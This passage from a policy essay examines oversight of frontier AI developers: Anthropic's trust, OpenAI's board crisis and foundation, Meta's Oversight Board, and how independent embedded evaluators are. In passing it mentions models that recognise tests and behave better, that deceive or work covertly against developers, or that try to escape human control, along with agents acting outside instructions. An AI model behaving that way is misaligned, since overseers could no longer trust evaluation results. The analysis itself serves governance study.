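The rules for changing the trust matter as much as its powers, because the trust could eventually block decisions worth a great deal of money. In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which was sympathetic to the structure, called this rule a failsafe for shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued instead that the rule might let investors strip the trust of its power whenever they disliked what it did. Outsiders could not settle the argument because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. Anthropic later published the agreement with its October filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

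Investors are now a smaller threat to the trust. Amazon and Google hold shares without general voting rights, and no ordinary shareholder vote can pass if the founders oppose it. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive a special class of share for this kind of purpose. It carries votes on a few specified matters but no claim on profits, and employees lose it if they join a competitor.

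One can defend this arrangement, since many people join Anthropic because they care about safety, and they may be the first to notice that a trustee has gone wrong. But they also have large sums at stake in the company's success. A dispute over a profitable but dangerous model might easily set the trust against the founders and most of the staff, who can overrule it.

### What the dropped pause commitment shows

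Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy then in force required the board to approve such changes after consulting the trust. Neither the trust nor any director it had chosen is known to have objected in public.

This is weak evidence that the trust is powerless. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while its rivals carried on, and a trustee who cared only about humanity could agree. The trust may have argued for changes in private, or it may have guessed what the founders wanted and gone along, a corporate version of prior compliance. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. The trust had also not filled all four of its seats at the time.

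The decision is better evidence about the promise itself. A board can normally withdraw a policy it adopted, and it will be most tempted to withdraw a promise to pause when pausing would be expensive. The government in Kydland and Prescott's example had the same problem with its promise not to build dams. A commitment that only the trust could lift would have been harder to drop, but Anthropic would have had to accept the trust's judgement on the most important decision it might ever face.

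The trust could at least explain its view. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress, ends with two pages of commentary from the trust. A report that the trustees wrote separately and published on their own schedule would be more useful when they disagreed with the company.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal power over a company as a board can have. OpenAI had started as a charity in 2015 and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. The charity's directors controlled the subsidiary, and their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity came before investors' returns. In its terms, the subsidiary advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but could not elect or remove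 any director.

On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as its chair, and he resigned.

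Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars.

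Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

The board's legal powers worked as written. No court reversed the dismissal, and no investor outvoted the directors. But OpenAI depended on its staff and Microsoft's computers, and the board controlled neither. According to press reports, Toner told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible interpretation of the directors' duty. But the staff were threatening to carry on the same work at Microsoft, under a board with ordinary duties, so refusing to give way would probably have destroyed OpenAI without slowing AI down.

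Altman's dismissal was not a clear test of whether a board would put safety ahead of profit. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that their reason was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. On her account, the breakdown in trust was partly a safety problem, because the directors could not rely on what the chief executive told them about safety.

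The directors also published almost no evidence, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four people who would not explain their decision. A fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff. Posen argued that an independent central bank needs powerful supporters, and OpenAI's board had none at the time.

Anthropic's founders and employees have legal means to overrule its trust, if Mowshowitz is right. OpenAI's staff managed something similar without any.

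### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI later planned to end the charity's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan after former employees and others objected, and after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth roughly 130 billion dollars. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

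The foundation's main protection is its special right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. This gives it control of the whole board, while Anthropic's trust controls a bare majority. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general that the company's directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. This goes further than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, because a director who voted to delay a dangerous model would not have to justify the delay financially.

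The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has explicit power to require the company to reduce a risk, and to halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but left that September. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. Under the undertakings, the chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he may observe the company's board meetings.

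When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two foundation directors, one of them the committee's chair, would have no seat on the company's board. The others could still serve on both boards, so a director who approved a launch plan in one meeting could be asked to overrule it in the next.

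The foundation also has a financial conflict of interest. Its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, and it has promised to spend 25 billion dollars on health and on protection against AI's risks. Halting a release could reduce the money available for both. Anthropic's trustees do not face this conflict, because the trust's share pays nothing.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has outside enforcers. It must tell the attorneys general of California and Delaware in advance about significant changes to its governance, and they can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose. Both are elected politicians, so this protection from industry depends on their willingness to use it. A California attorney general might hesitate to act against one of the state's most valuable companies, or might find that doing so is popular.

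### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the most extensive public record of the three bodies. It reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model. Meta created the board after years of criticism over its content decisions, and the board took its first cases in 2020.

A separate trust funds Meta's Oversight Board. Meta put in 130 million dollars in 2019 and promised another 150 million in 2022, and it cannot take the money back. The trustees appoint the board's members to three-year terms and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases. Meta chose the original trustees and helped select the first members. It also decides whether to provide more money when the trust runs low, so the board is better protected against punishment for a single decision than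 against Meta gradually losing interest.

Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations but does not have to follow them. For example, in 2023 the board reviewed a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend his accounts.

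Meta has a good record of complying with the board's binding rulings. By the board's count, Meta has also carried out, or started to carry out, about three-quarters of its recommendations. That figure counts small and large changes equally and relies partly on Meta's own progress reports. In January 2025, Meta made its most important decision about content in years, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening its rules on hateful speech, without first asking the board it had set up to review such decisions. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily.

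The board has also struggled to get information. In 2021 it complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. It could do so because it controls its own publications. Meta later asked it for a full opinion on the programme. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee publishes reasons for its decisions as regularly.

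A body like Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions about AI models on one narrow question, such as whether a model's test results satisfy the developer's published safety policy. But Meta's compliance with decisions about posts is poor evidence of how a company would react to an order to delay a launch, because delaying a leading model could cost its developer billions, while removing a post costs Meta almost nothing.

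### The eight points of control in three companies

| Point of control | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's safety committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Sitting trustees choose; a board committee gets notice | The foundation's board chooses | Trustees choose; Meta picked the first trustees |
| Removal | One-year terms, renewed by fellow trustees | The foundation's board can change the members | Only for breaking the code of conduct |
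| Instructions | The trustees decide how to use their share | The committee answers to the foundation's board | Meta cannot dictate rulings |
| Money | Trustees hold no equity | The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares | A separate trust, which Meta must top up |
| Staffing | Outsiders with other careers | Depends on the company's technical staff | Its own staff |
| Access to information | Advance notice of some actions | The chair can attend the company's board meetings | Meta answers questions, sometimes incompletely |
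| Publication | Commentary in the company's report | No regular public account of its decisions | Publishes rulings with reasons |
| Reorganisation | Founders and employees can reportedly overrule it | Attorneys general get notice of major changes | Meta can stop providing money |

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers have nothing equivalent. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never named its members. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure and failed to get one. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI, then dissolved it about a week later after employees objected to one of its members. Google DeepMind's own executives and researchers now run its internal safety councils. The council members may be knowledgeable and conscientious,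 but they work for the people they would have to restrain. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sits above the councils, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

Besides its ordinary board and internal offices for responsible AI, Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to approve releases of their most capable models. Microsoft later confirmed that in late 2022 it had tested a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine in India without that board's approval. An approval requirement does little if a product team can start a release without it.

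Elon Musk's company xAI was founded in Nevada as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had given up that status by May 2024. This shows that a public purpose in a company's charter offers little protection when the controlling owner can remove it. In February 2026, xAI became part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls. No body independent of Musk is known to have the power to stop xAI's models.

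### Could stop, would stop, has stopped

On paper, OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest power to stop a release. Anthropic's board can also stop one, and the company's trust can choose most of the directors. For example, when Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly bypassed the safeguards on two Anthropic models before launch, the directors could have postponed the models, which the institute had no power to do.

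Defenders of internal boards value this power for good reasons. Directors can ask for results that no outsider sees, and they can act without a new law and before the public knows that a model exists. If a chief executive ignores the board, it can fire them that day, whereas a regulator may face years in court. Ministers have no say in who sits on a company's board, so boards also have some protection from the political pressure that weakened the American testing centre.

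It is much more doubtful that they would use the power. According to Zinner, Anthropic owed suppliers about 70.7 billion dollars in the twelve months after September 2026, out of roughly 900 billion in commitments. Rijo reports that Google could tie 30 billion dollars of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. Zinner notes that nobody has shown a supplier using such rights to put pressure on the company. Suppliers would not need to, since any director can work out how a six-month delay would affect revenue. Anthropic's careful division of voting rights does not reduce this financial pressure, just as Microsoft's lack of a board seat did not protect OpenAI's directors in 2023.

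Directors also get most of their information from the managers they supervise. The members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both have run or overseen large organisations, and the Novartis chief executive will know a good deal about failed drug trials. But neither specialises in AI, so they must rely heavily on others to interpret test results. Outside evaluators working inside the company could give them a second opinion.

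Competition between developers gives even a conscientious board a reason to approve a release. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come when public benefit became costly, and she wondered whether pressure from Chinese models would make companies rethink their safeguards. A director may believe that a safer company should stay at the front. But that argument could justify almost any release, as long as a less careful competitor is close behind.

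There is no well-documented case of any of these boards stopping a major AI model over its managers' objections. OpenAI has postponed releases for safety reasons, including an open model in July 2025, but Altman announced that delay himself. The record may understate the boards' influence, because managers might hold a model back if they expect directors to object, and a director might privately talk a chief executive out of a launch without a recorded vote.

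Companies could, with little effort, make it easier to judge whether a board will act against their interest. Before each major release, the responsible committee could record what evidence it saw, whether anyone asked for a delay and how each member voted, then publish the record some months later with dangerous details removed. If a model later caused serious harm, outsiders could check whether the committee had seen a warning and approved the release anyway. A long series of unanimous approvals would not by itself prove that the members were obedient, since the models might all have been safe enough.

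## Are outside evaluators independent of the companies they test?

Directors who doubt their managers' account of a model can ask an outside evaluator for a second opinion. But the company usually chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see, and does not have to invite it back. Researchers cannot easily measure whether this makes AI evaluators lenient, because they have no correct answer to compare the findings with. Leniency is easier to detect in factory pollution audits, because a second team can measure emissions from the same chimney.

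### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, take air and water readings, and report to the plant and the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

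This system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the readings.

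The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new arrangement:

- each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings;
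- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants carried on as before. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants to check how honest the ordinary auditors were. In 29 per cent of cases, the ordinary auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. The ordinary audits were especially inaccurate on particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. According to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

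Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new arrangement. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This is the result most likely to carry over to AI. It suggests that a good reputation is not enough to show that an evaluator is independent, because the same people can behave differently when the company they are testing cannot replace them.

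The experiment cannot show which part of the new arrangement produced the results, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together. They have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, and they argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a clean report.

The repeat readings would also be the hardest part to copy in AI testing. Two teams can measure the sulphur dioxide from one chimney ten days apart and expect similar results, but equally good teams may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, and no laboratory measurement can settle the question. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Gujarat's plants could likewise behave better for an audit because they knew when the auditor was coming, but an unannounced visit could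 find them unprepared. Surprise is harder to achieve with a model that can recognise a test from its wording.

Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth.

Gujarat's regulator also had the legal power to close a plant or cut off its electricity, so plants had reason to worry about a truthful audit report. Even so, about three in ten filed no report in a typical year. An AI developer that receives a bad evaluation may suffer only embarrassment, so more honest evaluations might improve model safety less than more honest audits reduced factory pollution.

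### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

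Anthropic began in October with six staff from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, will have six people there for four months to assess whether models could work covertly against their developers.
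- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares two of these arrangements with those in Gujarat.

| | Ordinary audit in Gujarat | Gujarat experiment | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
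|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who controls access? | The law requires an audit | The law requires an audit | Anthropic | OpenAI, request by request |
| Who controls publication? | The auditor reports to the regulator | The auditor reports to the regulator | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Transluce, subject to wider redactions and a ban on some results |

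The developer chose the evaluator in every case. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the sensible standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on that work, but its consultants would find it awkward to sell a model that its evaluators had just criticised.

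Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is a good sign for its independence. But Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks like contract work for OpenAI, and that seems right because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings.

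### Access in place of a fee

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI. METR has also said that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits. This gives both groups an advantage over the Gujarat auditors, who relied on fees from the plants they audited.

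But an organisation that tests frontier models needs access to them, and a developer can withhold that access as easily as a fee. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet agreed the terms, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second. It has some protection because it kept the right to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

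METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. METR's staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR has.

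OpenAI grants less access than Anthropic does. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. By 4 December, Apollo Research was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let these evaluators in, which is a fair reason to welcome the pilots but is also why OpenAI can set their limits.

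### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, which include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to a Ukrainian account of the terms, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

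OpenAI has broader rights and can ask evaluators to delay publication and remove confidential information. Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of safety reports, but it could also keep an engineer's warning private if nobody had written it down. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

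The most serious restriction is on Transluce. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish those results. If Apollo is right about where the worst risks arise, these internal models are the ones evaluators most need to see. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will still receive the full report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of its agreement. This right places little burden on the developer and helps readers a good deal, because they at least learn that something is missing and whether it affected the conclusion.

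### METR's record with Anthropic

The best evidence that METR is independent in practice is what it has published about Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also reviewed a corrected version, but it published both reviews and advised readers to use the original.

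In November METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, this time under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In the August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but more reassuring than its private analysis, and outsiders would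 not have known this without METR. They still cannot check the calculation, because much of the evidence remains secret.

Most of the Gujarat auditors' clients would not have put up with reviews like these. But METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing that the danger was low. It has not yet said publicly that a profitable Anthropic model is too dangerous to use, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would still give it access if it did.

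### Too few experts and no settled standards

Gyges also objects to METR's social ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under the rules for financial auditors, someone who had lived with or dated a person at the audited company would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably fail this test.

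Few people can do this work, and strict rules of this kind would exclude many of them, as would a long ban on moving between regulators and industry. Most people who know how a model might fake good behaviour during a test have worked at a leading developer or with people who have.

This objection is a good reason not to ban everyone with a past job or a friend in the industry, but it does little to justify allowing evaluators to hold shares in the company or have a sales partnership with it, since plenty of capable people have neither. Recusal would deal with most personal ties, and METR, which has six people at Anthropic, should be able to find some without close friends there.

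The lack of standards is a deeper problem. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A model may do well on a test only because it learned to pass during training.

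Without a standard for judging results, two honest evaluators can reach opposite conclusions, and the company can invite back the one it prefers. Even if evaluators were assigned at random, the results would depend partly on which one was chosen. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop. Broad redaction rights would hinder this, so they are more harmful than they look in a single report. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, which Transluce will use, for the conditions under which evaluators work. This should make evaluators' independence easier to compare, but the standard can't be used to decide how much deception in a model is too much.

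### Four proposals

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those requiring access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle security, company procedures and tests that need only ordinary access. Under this arrangement, fewer people would see the most sensitive information, and the evaluator would no longer worry about being rehired. They think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Direct public testing would also give ministers more influence over the results, a serious drawback when the American institute has largely stopped publishing and the British one has no legal protection.

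Another proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have governments license private bodies to certify developers who opt in. Those developers would get some protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Private bodies could pay staff well and update their tests quickly. But Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though the regulator could revoke their licences. If the developer chooses its verifier, a licence does little to keep the verifier's reports accurate unless somebody regularly repeats its work.

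*Both eyes open*, the theoretical study of private regulators, recommends that governments pay them unless they miss something they should have found. If regulators are paid only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies may adapt to how hard the regulators look, which discourages the regulators from developing better tests. The recommended arrangement again requires a second body that can discover what the regulators missed.

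A compulsory levy on developers would come closest to the Gujarat experiment. A separate body would collect the money, assign an evaluator to each developer and pay the evaluator a fixed rate. Cost is not a serious obstacle. Twenty teams of six people, at a generous estimate of a million dollars a person, would cost 120 million dollars a year, less than a fifth of one per cent of what Anthropic alone owes its suppliers over twelve months. Getting the levy passed into law may be harder. When the US Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, three former heads of the SEC supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the law. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no country that had enacted a reform fundamentally changing third-party auditors' incentives.

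The last proposal, a legal right of access, is probably the most valuable single change for non-profit evaluators, because they depend on access. The right would have to belong to a public body or to evaluators approved by one, since a developer cannot open its most dangerous models to anyone who asks.

By early December 2026, the EU had gone further than any other jurisdiction in writing independent evaluation into law. The Commission can demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. It also has a role in assigning certifiers for some high-risk products, although that work has hardly begun. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models unless a company has searched and found nobody qualified.

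No country is known to fund outside evaluation of frontier models through a levy. California requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but leaves the choice to them. Congress has passed none of the four proposals. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they can still pick which ones. British ministers have rejected compulsory independent testing.
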